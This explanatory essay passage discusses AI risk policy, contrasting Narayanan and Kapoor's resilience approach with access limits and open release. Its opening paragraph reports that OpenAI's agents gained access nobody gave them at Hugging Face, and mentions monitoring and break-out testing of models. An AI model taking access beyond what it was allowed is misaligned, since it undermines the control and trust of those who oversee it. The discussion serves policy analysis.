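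A capable agent may gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Limits on access are therefore least reliable for the most capable agents, which need them most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that a company shouldn't rely only on isolating a highly capable model. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a product is on sale, companies face commercial pressure to loosen such limits, because an agent that can't log in to anything is of little use to customers.

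Narayanan and Kapoor also want to make society more resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from attacks whoever has the technology. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether a salesperson or a fraudster will send it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters than restrict the model that writes it. They also favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who report security flaws, and helping hospitals and schools protect their computers. They oppose licences to build AI and bans on freely downloadable models because such rules would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect every product that uses it.

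Programs that search for software flaws have been better at it than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But many of these programs only find flaws, which a person must then turn into attacks, while Astra can do both. A small hospital may also take months to install a repair that an attacker can study in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition won't be smooth and that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run.

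Their case for resilience assumes there is enough time to build it. They admit that governments have neglected resilience because it needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Even if businesses adopt it slowly, attackers could use it sooner.

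The most serious objection concerns open release. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and think three would help whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes promoting competition by letting people download powerful models, and they acknowledge this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but once thousands of people have copied a model, a government can't recall the copies.
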